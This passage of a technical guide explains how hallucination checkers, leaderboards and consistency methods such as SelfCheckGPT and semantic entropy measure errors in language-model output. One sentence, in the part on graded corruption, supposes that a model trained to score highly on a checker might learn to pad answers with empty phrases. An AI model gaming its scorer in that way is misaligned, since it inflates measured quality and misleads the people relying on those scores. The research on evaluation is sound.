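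Suppose a source reads "The company will close its Leeds office in March", and a summary gives the month as May. The false claim shares seven of its eight word pairs with the source, so it looks well supported. A correct paraphrase, such as "The firm is shutting its Leeds branch this spring", shares only one. Godbole and Jia found that all five checkers were more likely to reject supported claims when they shared few word pairs with the source.

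Hobbs and Hinson's results suggest that this weakness persists. Unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN typically have one wrong detail in otherwise accurate text. Reader A caught 21 of these 57 unsupported summaries, and GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked each summary one sentence at a time. Splitting helps here because the benchmark treats the whole summary as one claim. AggreFact-XSum has one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily. Reader A wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the supported ones, and GauntletScore wrongly flagged more than a third.

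Cutting a source into chunks also causes false alarms, for the reason shown in the lease example. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on 500-token chunks. On WiCE, chunking raised the catch rate from 86% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 36%.

They then looked for claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single chunk, a sign that the supporting facts were spread out. On eight of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. A checker that can read the whole document avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, a person should check a few flagged claims that draw on distant passages.

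### Which kinds of error get through

The human labels used in these comparisons are sometimes wrong. *TRUE* re-examined 80 examples that its three best methods had all got wrong, and found that the labels were at fault in 35. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting errors in correct text, so that they know in advance what is wrong.

Bai and colleagues used language models to plant errors in summaries of news and encyclopaedia articles. Their test set has 267 summaries with a planted error and 252 without one. The table gives the number of faulty summaries that three general models passed as error-free:

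| Planted error | Summaries | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | 85 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong person or thing | 21 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Statement attached to the wrong person or thing | 64 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Reversed order or cause | 30 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Added information | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models detected added information every time but often missed reversals of order or cause, such as changing "Sales fell after the company raised prices" to "The company raised prices after sales fell." Both events are in the source and nearly all the words match, but the relation between the events is wrong. GPT-4o missed 18 of these 30 errors. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%, but it is clearly higher than for the other types of error.

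This weakness seems fixable. Bai and colleagues trained two checkers on planted errors of the same kinds, and each wrongly accepted only one of the 30 reversals. These checkers had an advantage, because their training errors were made by the same method as the test errors.

Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. Bai and colleagues ran the same checkers on FRANK, a dataset of mistakes made by summarisation systems. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 90% on the planted errors and 77% on FRANK. FactCG, a small specialised checker, dropped from 88% to 67%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored around 70% on both. Testing a checker only on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it works.

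### What happens as an answer gets worse

A useful checker should also give lower scores to answers with more errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 questions from Google searches and their reference answers. For each question, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of the answer and then four versions, each with more mistakes than the last. In one example, the first corrupted version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The next changes the year to 1781, and by the last version the colonies are breaking away from Spain.

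The study compared two ways of scoring the altered answers. In one, a language model read the reference and the altered answer and gave a single score. In the other, a program split the text into claims, checked each one, and calculated a score from the results. The researchers measured how well the scores followed the level of corruption with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. A tau of −1 would mean that scores always fell as corruption increased, and 0 would mean no relation.

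The single-score judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, and the claim-by-claim programs from −0.94 to −0.96. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, appeared in both groups. It scored −0.86 as a judge, but the result was −0.94 when it only split the text and an NLI model did the checking. The choice of language model therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups.

These results have limits. The corrupted versions contain progressively more errors, which suits a method that counts claims, while a judge might reasonably give a very low score after the first serious mistake. The judges were also fairly small models that are now old. Each answer began as a paraphrase of its reference, so the checker never had to find evidence in a long document, which LLM-AggreFact requires. The study is good evidence for splitting an answer to measure how much of it is wrong, but weaker evidence that splitting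 improves a yes-or-no verdict.

Ramprasad and Wallace, cited by Gharsallah and colleagues, found that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" could raise the scores of specialised checkers, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, even though the facts stayed the same. A model trained to get high scores from such a checker might learn to pad its answers.

### Estimating how often a system makes errors

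Developers often use a checker to estimate how many unsupported claims a system produces. Godbole and Jia found that these estimates could be far off, in either direction. The following results are for one system that summarised interviews in TofuEval-MediaSum:

| Judged by | Claims judged unsupported | Summaries with at least one such claim |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
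| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had almost the same balanced accuracy on this dataset (68.5% and 68.8%), but GPT-4-turbo flagged one summary in five as faulty and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged four in five.

A short formula explains how this can happen. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share that the checker flags is

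m = uc + (1 − u)f

Missed errors pull the estimate down and false alarms push it up. In the earlier example with 50 unsupported claims in 1,000, the checker flags 13.7% of claims although only 5% are unsupported. If c and f are known, it is possible to work backwards:

u = (m − f) / (c − f)

With the same figures, (0.137 − 0.109) / (0.666 − 0.109) gives 5% again. However, the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 8% on the new text instead of 10.9%, the checker will flag about 10.9% of claims, and the formula will give an error rate of roughly zero instead of 5%.

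Godbole and Jia tried this correction and two ways of changing the checker's cut-off. They used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and the four parts of RAGTruth, calibrated each method on the labelled output of one system, and tested it on the other five. The table gives the average error in the estimated rate, in percentage points:

| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Cut-off that matches the known error rate | Cut-off with the best balanced accuracy |
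|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Business descriptions from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The only method that helped everywhere was choosing the cut-off at which the checker flagged the same share of claims as the human annotators. Even then, the average worst error on the Yelp data was 13.1 points. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy made every estimate worse, probably because balanced accuracy can be high despite many false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. The formula helped on only one of the four parts. It did especially badly when Godbole and Jia calibrated it on the system with the fewest errors, because that system made too few unsupported claims to measure the catch rate properly.

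### Leaderboards that use a checker as the judge

Public hallucination leaderboards depend on the same kind of estimate. The best known belongs to Vectara, a company that sells a checker called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). Vectara asks each language model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, then uses HHEM to give every summary a score between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and Vectara publishes their share as the model's hallucination rate.

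When Vectara launched the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI still had higher rates (6.5% to 19.2%) than GPT-4.1 (5.6%), which was released in April 2025.

Because the number of articles is large, chance variation in which ones were chosen would move a 10% rate by only about 0.7 points either way. That margin does not include the checker's own errors, which testing more articles would not remove.

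A checker's catch and false-alarm rates depend on how a model writes, so the error rates published using HHEM can rank models in the wrong order. For example, model X might make errors in 5% of its summaries and paraphrase freely, which gives it a false-alarm rate of 15%. Model Y might make errors in 8% but stay close to the source's wording, which gives it a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the checker catches two thirds of the errors from both, it will report error rates of 17.6% for X and 9.9% for Y, so Y will look more accurate even though it makes more errors. If HHEM had the same catch and false-alarm rates for every model, the published error rates would still be inaccurate, but the ranking would be right. With Reader A's average rates, for instance, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 5.6, and the better model would still rank higher.

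There is some evidence that these errors make rankings less accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared an earlier version of the leaderboard, which used the open version of HHEM, with a ranking of ten models based on human labels. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, where a random ranking would get about 22 wrong. Most of the researchers had worked at Vectara, so they had little reason to exaggerate the leaderboard's faults.

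The 75 human-labeled articles in this comparison are a hard test, since the researchers chose them because several checkers, including HHEM, disagreed about their summaries. On these articles, the open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of only 52.6% when judging whole summaries, but it scored between 64% and 77% on three other datasets. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version and different articles, so its ranking may be better.

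Godbole and Jia's results are more encouraging about large differences. They compared pairs of systems on several datasets and tested whether the checkers matched the human labels on which differences were statistically significant. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%. In each error, the checker either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they showed. No checker rated the significantly worse system as better.

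Tamber and colleagues propose a judge called FaithJudge, which is given other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on their errors, before it assesses a new one. It put six of the 45 pairs in the wrong order instead of 16. On the same hard material, it caught 81% of the summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. People have to annotate several summaries of every article first, so the method works for a fixed benchmark but not for checking new documents.

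Tamber and colleagues also found that the order of the ten models changed with the type of error they counted, even when people did all the labelling. Vectara's instructions tell models to use only the supplied article, so its hallucination rates measure whether the article supports a summary, not whether the summary is true. A model that copied parts of the article word for word would have almost no hallucinations, but its summaries would be poor.

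Small differences on such a leaderboard are therefore weak grounds for choosing a model. A buyer comparing two models can have people label a sample of summaries from each, including some that the checker passed, and see whether the checker's error rates are similar for both. If they differ, the human labels are a better basis for choosing than the published ranking.

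## How to ask again and measure disagreement

A consistency test samples several answers from the model, compares them and turns the comparison into a score. The comparison is easy when the answers are single numbers and much harder when they are paragraphs, so researchers have developed different methods for different kinds of answer.

### Drawing the samples

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the odds first. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets the new probability

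p^(1/T) / (the sum of this quantity over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token, and at 0 the software always picks it.

Suppose a model has written "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" and assigns a probability of 60% to C and 40% to D as the final letter. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of C to 69%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 98%. Ten samples at 0.1 would all agree on C about 84% of the time, even though the model originally gave C a probability of only 60%.

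Very high temperatures, by contrast, make answers harder to compare. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, tested a range of temperatures on OPT, an early family of open models, and got the best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the text supplied with the question, and the program that judged whether two answers meant the same thing was right only 61% of the time, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures.

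Farquhar and colleagues later used a temperature of 1 with newer models and found that sampling details made little difference. At each step, they sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens (top-k sampling) and only from the smallest group that held 90% of the probability (top-p sampling).

Users of commercial models can't always choose these settings. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) notes that OpenAI fixes the temperature of gpt-5-mini at 1. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes the error message that appears when a program requests 0.2. Settings are easier to misreport with Claude 5 Sonnet, which ignores requested temperature, top-p and top-k values, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so a researcher could report a temperature of 0.5 that the model never used.

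A consistency test can still work at a fixed temperature, as long as the replies can vary without becoming random. Asking about a few obscure facts several times each is a quick way to check this. If the replies never differ, even where the model is probably guessing, then agreement on other questions is weak evidence that those answers are reliable.

Each sample should come from a new conversation with an identical prompt, because the model may repeat earlier replies that remain in the conversation. Most methods also need a main answer, the one the user will see. Farquhar and colleagues sampled theirs at a temperature of 0.1 to get close to the model's most likely answer. If the temperature can't be changed, the first reply can serve as the main answer.

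### The share of samples that agree

The simplest score is the share of samples that match the main answer:

agreement = matching samples / all samples

If the main answer names G12C and six of the ten samples do too, the agreement is 0.6. Subtracting it from 1 gives a risk score of 0.4.

This score developed from a method for improving answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to reason step by step before answering. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and chose the most common final answer. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. When PaLM-540B chose the most likely token at every step, it failed to subtract the last 15 miles and answered that the stops were 40 miles apart. Two sampled chains reached the correct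 answer of 25 miles through different steps.

Majority voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model gave it, but this made almost no difference because the probabilities were similar. They found that accuracy was higher on questions where a larger share of the chains agreed with the winning answer, and suggested using this share to estimate the model's uncertainty.

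The share of samples that match the main answer can differ from the share that match the majority answer. Suppose the main answer names G12D, four of ten samples match it, and the other six agree on a different answer. The main answer's agreement is then 0.4, and the majority's share is 0.6. A user about to rely on the main answer needs the first figure. The second shows how consistent the model's answers are overall.

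Counting matches works well for numbers, multiple-choice letters and short names, but badly for free text, because a simple program would treat "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C mutant of KRAS" as different answers.

### SelfCheckGPT: comparing a passage sentence by sentence

Two samples of a biography will rarely share a whole sentence, even if they agree on every fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore tests each sentence of the main answer against the other samples, much as one would check it against a source.

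They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about a person or concept at a temperature of 0, then 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. An NLI model compared each sentence of the first passage, as hypothesis, with each whole sample, as premise. Its raw scores for entailment, e, and contradiction, k, give a probability of contradiction:

P = exp(k) / [exp(e) + exp(k)]

The sentence's risk score is the average of this probability over the N samples:

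S = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they contradict it. This example uses four samples and invented probabilities. Sample 3 names G12D and the others name G12C.

| Sentence in the main answer | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib is a cancer drug. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
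| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D. | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Only the second sentence is suspect. To score a whole passage, Manakul and colleagues average the sentence scores, which gives 0.38 here. As in a source check, the average can hide a single error.

The formula leaves out the "neutral" label, as does the potsawee model described earlier, which comes from the same first author. As a result, a sample that doesn't mention a fact can count heavily against it. For example, if the raw scores for such a sample are 4 for neutral, −1 for contradiction and −2 for entailment, the probability of contradiction is 73% without the neutral label, but would be under 1% with all three labels.

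A second version of SelfCheckGPT replaces the NLI model with a prompted language model. The program gives this model one sample and one sentence, and prompts it to answer whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the program again averages over the samples. A sample that omits a true detail doesn't support it, so the answer should be "No". This version is therefore likely to give high risk scores to correct facts that the samples rarely mention.

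The prompted version did best in the paper's tests, with the NLI version close behind, but the prompted version needs about 160 calls to a language model per passage, because the passages averaged eight sentences and each sentence is compared with 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues tried three other ways to compare the texts. One measures the similarity of sentences, another generates multiple-choice questions about the main passage and answers them from the samples, and the third looks for words in the main passage that are rare in the samples.

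### From entropy over words to entropy over meanings

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of one answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, instead measures how undecided the model is about a question. It is based on entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. The unit is the nat because the logarithm here is natural.

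The most direct way to apply this to a language model is to treat every possible sequence of words as a separate outcome. The probability of a sequence s in reply to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(s | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | t₁, x) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂, x) × …

However, rewording inflates this entropy. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of possible replies to "What is the capital of France?"

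| Probability | Replies in case 1 | Replies in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| **Entropy over wordings** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Entropy over meanings** | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In case 1, the model splits its probability mainly between two cities. In case 2, it gives Paris a probability of 90%, split between different phrasings. The entropy over wordings is the same in both cases.

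The solution is to put replies with the same meaning into a cluster and add up their probabilities before calculating the entropy. For a meaning cluster c,

P(c | x) = the sum of P(s | x) over every reply s in c

and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −[P(c₁ | x) ln P(c₁ | x) + P(c₂ | x) ln P(c₂ | x) + …]

In case 2, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one cluster with a probability of 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. In case 1 there is nothing to merge, so the entropy stays at 0.94.

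### Sorting the samples into clusters

Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other. The program sorts the samples as follows:

1. Put the first sample in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next sample and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. Include the question with both answers, and test for entailment in each direction.
3. If each answer entails the other, add the new sample to that cluster. Otherwise, try the next cluster.
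4. If the sample matches none of the clusters, start a new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every sample is in a cluster.

The program compares a new sample with only one member of each cluster because having the same meaning is transitive. If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. This saves many comparisons when the samples agree. Ten samples need nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison takes up to two entailment tests. But entailment models make mistakes, so the order of the samples can affect the clusters.

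Kuhn and colleagues used a small NLI model for the entailment tests. For answers of about a sentence, Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and both answers and asked it to choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. In a blog post about their paper, they say that comparing two answers is generally much easier for models than answering the original question.

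### Turning the clusters into a score

A program can't list every reply a model might give, so it has to estimate semantic entropy from the samples. If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the program can add the probabilities of the samples in each cluster, then divide each sum by the total so that the clusters' probabilities sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues first adjust each sample's probability for its length by averaging the logarithms of its token probabilities instead of adding them. Without this adjustment, long answers would seem improbable just because they contain more tokens.

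The 2023 paper instead averaged −ln P over the clusters, giving each cluster equal weight. For clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting the clusters by their probabilities works much better. Because the estimates differ, scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

The discrete version of semantic entropy needs no token probabilities. It takes the share of samples in each cluster as that cluster's probability. If a cluster contains nᵢ of the M samples,

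P(cᵢ | x) ≈ nᵢ / M

This version works with any model that returns text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version. By default, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 1.

Suppose ten samples about sotorasib fall into three clusters, with seven naming G12C in various wordings, two naming G12D and one naming EGFR, a different protein:

| Meaning cluster | Samples | Share, p | −p ln p |
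|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. With ten samples, it can range from ln 1 = 0, when all the samples mean the same thing, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when they all mean different things.

Entropy and agreement can rank questions differently because entropy depends on the number of rival answers as well as the size of the largest cluster. The earlier split of six samples for G12C and four for G12D has an entropy of 0.67, which is lower than in the 7–2–1 case and suggests less uncertainty. But the majority answer's share is also lower, at 60% compared with 70%, which suggests more uncertainty.

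Semantic entropy is also a score for the question, not for any one answer. The 7–2–1 split scores 0.80 whether the main answer names G12C, G12D or EGFR. Recording which cluster contains the main answer is therefore useful, because an answer in one of the small clusters disagrees with most of the model's samples.

The maximum score depends on the number of samples. With five samples it is ln 5, or 1.61. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that scores always run from 0 to 1. The 7–2–1 example then scores 0.80 / 2.30, or 0.35. A split of 80% to 20% still scores differently depending on the number of samples, 0.31 with five and 0.22 with ten, so a threshold chosen for one sample size may not suit another. Some software uses base-2 logarithms, which would turn 0.80 nats into 1.16 bits.

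Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this computation by using a simple classifier. They drew ten samples for each training question, calculated the semantic entropy, and trained the classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether the entropy would be high or low. The classifier can then assess a new question from a single answer. However, it needs access to those activations, which commercial providers seldom give, and it was less accurate than sampling in the paper's experiments.

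### Long answers

Semantic entropy works best when an answer makes a single point. Two accurate biographies of the same person may cover different parts of her life, in which case neither entails the other. Ten such biographies would form ten clusters and get the maximum score of 2.30, even though all of them are accurate.

Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, given the same opening, a model may write about the person's family in one sample and her profession in the next. The samples then differ because more than one topic could come next, which has little to do with whether the model can state the facts correctly.

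Regenerated passages can also agree with each other when they are wrong. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give the example of a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. Further samples contained much the same biography. But when the researchers asked the model about the person's profession in a separate session, its answers varied.

Farquhar and colleagues instead turn a long answer into many short questions:

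1. A language model lists the factual claims in the passage.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer. The prompt tells it to avoid yes-or-no questions and not to give away specific facts from the claim.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program calculates the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
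5. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

Suppose a biography of an invented scientist claims that she was born in Graz in 1931. To keep the example short, assume that there are only two questions:

| Question | New answers | Clusters, including the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was she born? | 1931, 1931, 1931 | 4 | 0 |
| In which city was she born? | Graz, Vienna, Linz | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |

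The claim's score is the average, 0.52. The model seems sure of the year but not of the city. Keeping the score for each question lets a user see which part of a claim is doubtful, which the average alone does not show.

Including the original claim in step 4 helps catch cases where the new answers agree with one another but not with the passage. If all three new answers had been "Vienna", the entropy of those answers alone would be zero. Including the claim adds a second cluster with one member, which raises the entropy to 0.56.

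The clustering rule has to change slightly because the claim is a full sentence and the new answers are only a few words long. "She was born in Graz in 1931" entails that she was born in Graz, but not the reverse. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues therefore put two answers in the same cluster if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

Refusals also need a special rule, because a program could count "unknown" repeated every time as perfect agreement. Farquhar and colleagues assign the maximum uncertainty to a question when more than half of the answers contain words such as "unknown" or "not available".

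The procedure takes a lot of computing. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 21 biographies by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, a typical biography needs almost 130 new answers, plus the model calls needed to extract claims and write questions.

The new answers also depend partly on the passage. The prompt in step 3 includes the text before the claim, which identifies whom the question is about but may also lead the model to repeat an earlier mistake. Fan and colleagues leave this text out. They ask up to three questions per claim in a separate session, then have the same model estimate what percentage of its answers contradict the claim or earlier claims. They give a higher uncertainty weight to a claim that follows several contradicted ones, since the model may have invented it to fit them. On biographies, the average contradiction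 rate ranged from 7% for GPT-4o to 32% for a Mistral model, by the models' own estimates.

The hardest step is writing good questions. Farquhar and colleagues call this step the main source of errors in their procedure. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows why very small claims make it harder. One of its examples is the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, including comedian, writer and presenter, so the sampled answers could disagree without any of them being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives away the answer. A larger claim that lists all her professions is easier to turn into a question, because the full list is the only correct answer.

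Bouchard and colleagues also tested a method that needs no questions. It regenerates the whole passage m times and measures how strongly each new passage entails each claim in the original:

support(c) = [p(y₁, c) + p(y₂, c) + … + p(y_m, c)] / m

Here p(y, c) is the probability that passage y entails claim c. The method is close to SelfCheckGPT, but it uses claims instead of sentences and entailment instead of contradiction. It only checks whether each new passage supports a claim somewhere in its text, which avoids the problem of comparing whole passages. With about 25 claims and ten new passages, it takes 250 entailment tests, which a small NLI model can run with little compute.

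This method identified wrong claims better than the question method in all ten combinations of model and dataset that Bouchard and colleagues tried. The comparison was not entirely fair to Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, because the test used smaller claims and only one question for each. Still, comparing claims with regenerated passages is a sensible first choice for long answers because it is simpler and takes less computation. Separate questions are more useful for claims that the new passages rarely mention, or when the whole passage may rest on an early mistake.

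## How the comparison method and the number of samples change the score

A consistency score depends on both the answers and the tool that decides which of them mean the same thing. In the earlier example, ten samples about sotorasib split 7–2–1 between KRAS G12C, KRAS G12D and EGFR, which gave a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats. Suppose four of the seven G12C samples contain only the name, while the other three add that the mutation occurs in some lung cancers. If an NLI model puts those three in a separate cluster, the entropy rises to 1.28 nats, even though the language model's answers are the same.

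Wrongly splitting answers causes false alarms, but a tool can also hide real disagreement by merging answers that it should keep apart. For example, G12C and G12D differ by one letter, and merging them would leave clusters of nine and one, with an entropy of 0.33.

### How often the clusters are wrong

NLI models seem to handle short answers well, since Kuhn and colleagues reported an accuracy of over 92%. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) also clustered short answers with an NLI model, and they report that their own check supported this choice.

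McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found more mistakes. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions that had more than one right answer, and had a person sort the answers by meaning. The table gives the share of answer pairs for which the tool and the person agreed on whether the two meant the same thing.

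| Tool | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, judging entailment | 84% | 80% |
| Small NLI model | 85% | 89% |
| Sentence embeddings, five settings | 66–82% | 60–80% |

A comparison tool with 80% agreement on pairs can still make consistent answers look inconsistent. Ten samples make 45 pairs. If all ten mean the same thing but the tool puts one in a separate group, it gets nine pairs wrong, which is 80% agreement, and the entropy is 0.33 instead of zero. The entropy is the same when one sample in ten really does disagree.

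Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested an NLI model on pairs of answers that were likely to be difficult for it. They sampled 20 answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. For example, they paired "Charles Darwin" with a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. Across 1,000 such pairs, the model gave a mean entailment probability of only 0.29, averaged over the two directions.

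The score should be somewhat low because "Charles Darwin" does not entail a publication date, so entailment should fail in one direction. But the longer answer does entail the shorter one, so a reliable model would average about 0.5. A mean of 0.29 implies that even the easier direction averaged at most 0.58.

Sentence encoders can rate contradictory answers as more similar than answers that agree. They turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Hoche and colleagues had a language model change only the key fact in a correct answer, for example from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The mean similarity was 0.91 for these contradictory pairs, but only 0.36 for pairs made up of a full correct sentence and the bare name or phrase from the answer key. Changing the cut-off won't help much here, because one low enough to accept the matching pairs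 would also accept most of the contradictory ones.

NLI models look much worse in Hoche and colleagues' results than in McCabe and colleagues', mainly because the pairs were harder. Hoche and colleagues chose the extremes of length and let answers be any length, while McCabe and colleagues counted every pair and asked questions that could be answered in a few words. The studies also define a match differently. Hoche and colleagues count two correct answers as a match even if one adds a detail, but under strict mutual entailment the extra detail is a difference. Asking the model for a short phrase therefore makes sense when the samples are only for a consistency test.

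### Dates, hedges and near-matches

Short answers can differ in precision. Asked when people first reached the top of Everest, a model might answer "1953", "May 1953" and "29 May 1953" in three samples. Each more precise answer entails the less precise ones, but not the reverse. Strict mutual entailment therefore gives three clusters and an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three samples, though few people would call this disagreement. If the question asks only for the year, the month and day are irrelevant, but the tool may still treat them as a difference.

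Hedged answers can also be clustered in more than one way. "Probably G12C" names the same mutant as "G12C" with less confidence, so a tool could reasonably merge them or keep them apart. "Either G12C or G12D" is harder to place. Under the strict rule, it forms its own cluster and raises the entropy, which seems fair because the answer doesn't specify one mutant. Under the looser rule for long answers, which accepts entailment in one direction, "G12C" and "G12D" can both join the hedged answer's cluster if the hedged answer comes first. The entropy is then zero even though "G12C" and "G12D" contradict each other.

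The order of the samples can change the score because the clustering relies on equivalence being transitive, and a tool's judgements may not be. The tool might match "1953" with "May 1953", and "May 1953" with "29 May 1953", but not "1953" with "29 May 1953". If "May 1953" comes first, all three answers end up together and the entropy is zero. If "1953" comes first, "29 May 1953" ends up alone and the entropy is 0.64. Rerunning the clustering with the samples in a different order is a simple way to find such cases.

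Kernel language entropy avoids yes-or-no decisions about clusters by using graded similarities. The program treats the samples as points in a network and gives each pair a weight, such as the NLI model's entailment probability. With these weights in a matrix W, and each sample's total weight on the diagonal of a matrix D, it calculates

L = D − W and K = e^(−tL)

K describes how something would spread through the network along the links, and t sets how far it spreads. The program then scales K so that its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

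−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λ_N ln λ_N)

Near-matches now raise the score less than contradictions do. But the scale differs from that of semantic entropy. With t at 0.3, the value Hoche and colleagues used, ten samples that match perfectly with weights of 1 score 1.30 instead of zero, while ten unrelated samples still score 2.30.

### A comparison model built for the job

Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison tool limits these methods more than the formula does. They trained a sentence encoder to compare answers to a given question. A language model answered 3,160 questions ten times each, and another model marked the answers right or wrong against an answer key. Two right answers to the same question formed a matching pair, and a right and a wrong answer formed a mismatched pair. With s as the similarity of two answers, training reduced this quantity:

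max { 0, s(right, wrong) − s(right, other right) + 0.2 }

The training loss reaches zero when the matching pair scores at least 0.2 higher than the mismatched one. All the answers concern the same question, so the encoder can't separate them by topic and has to use the fact that differs. After training, the mean similarity was 0.80 between short and long versions of a correct answer, and 0.45 for pairs with an altered fact.

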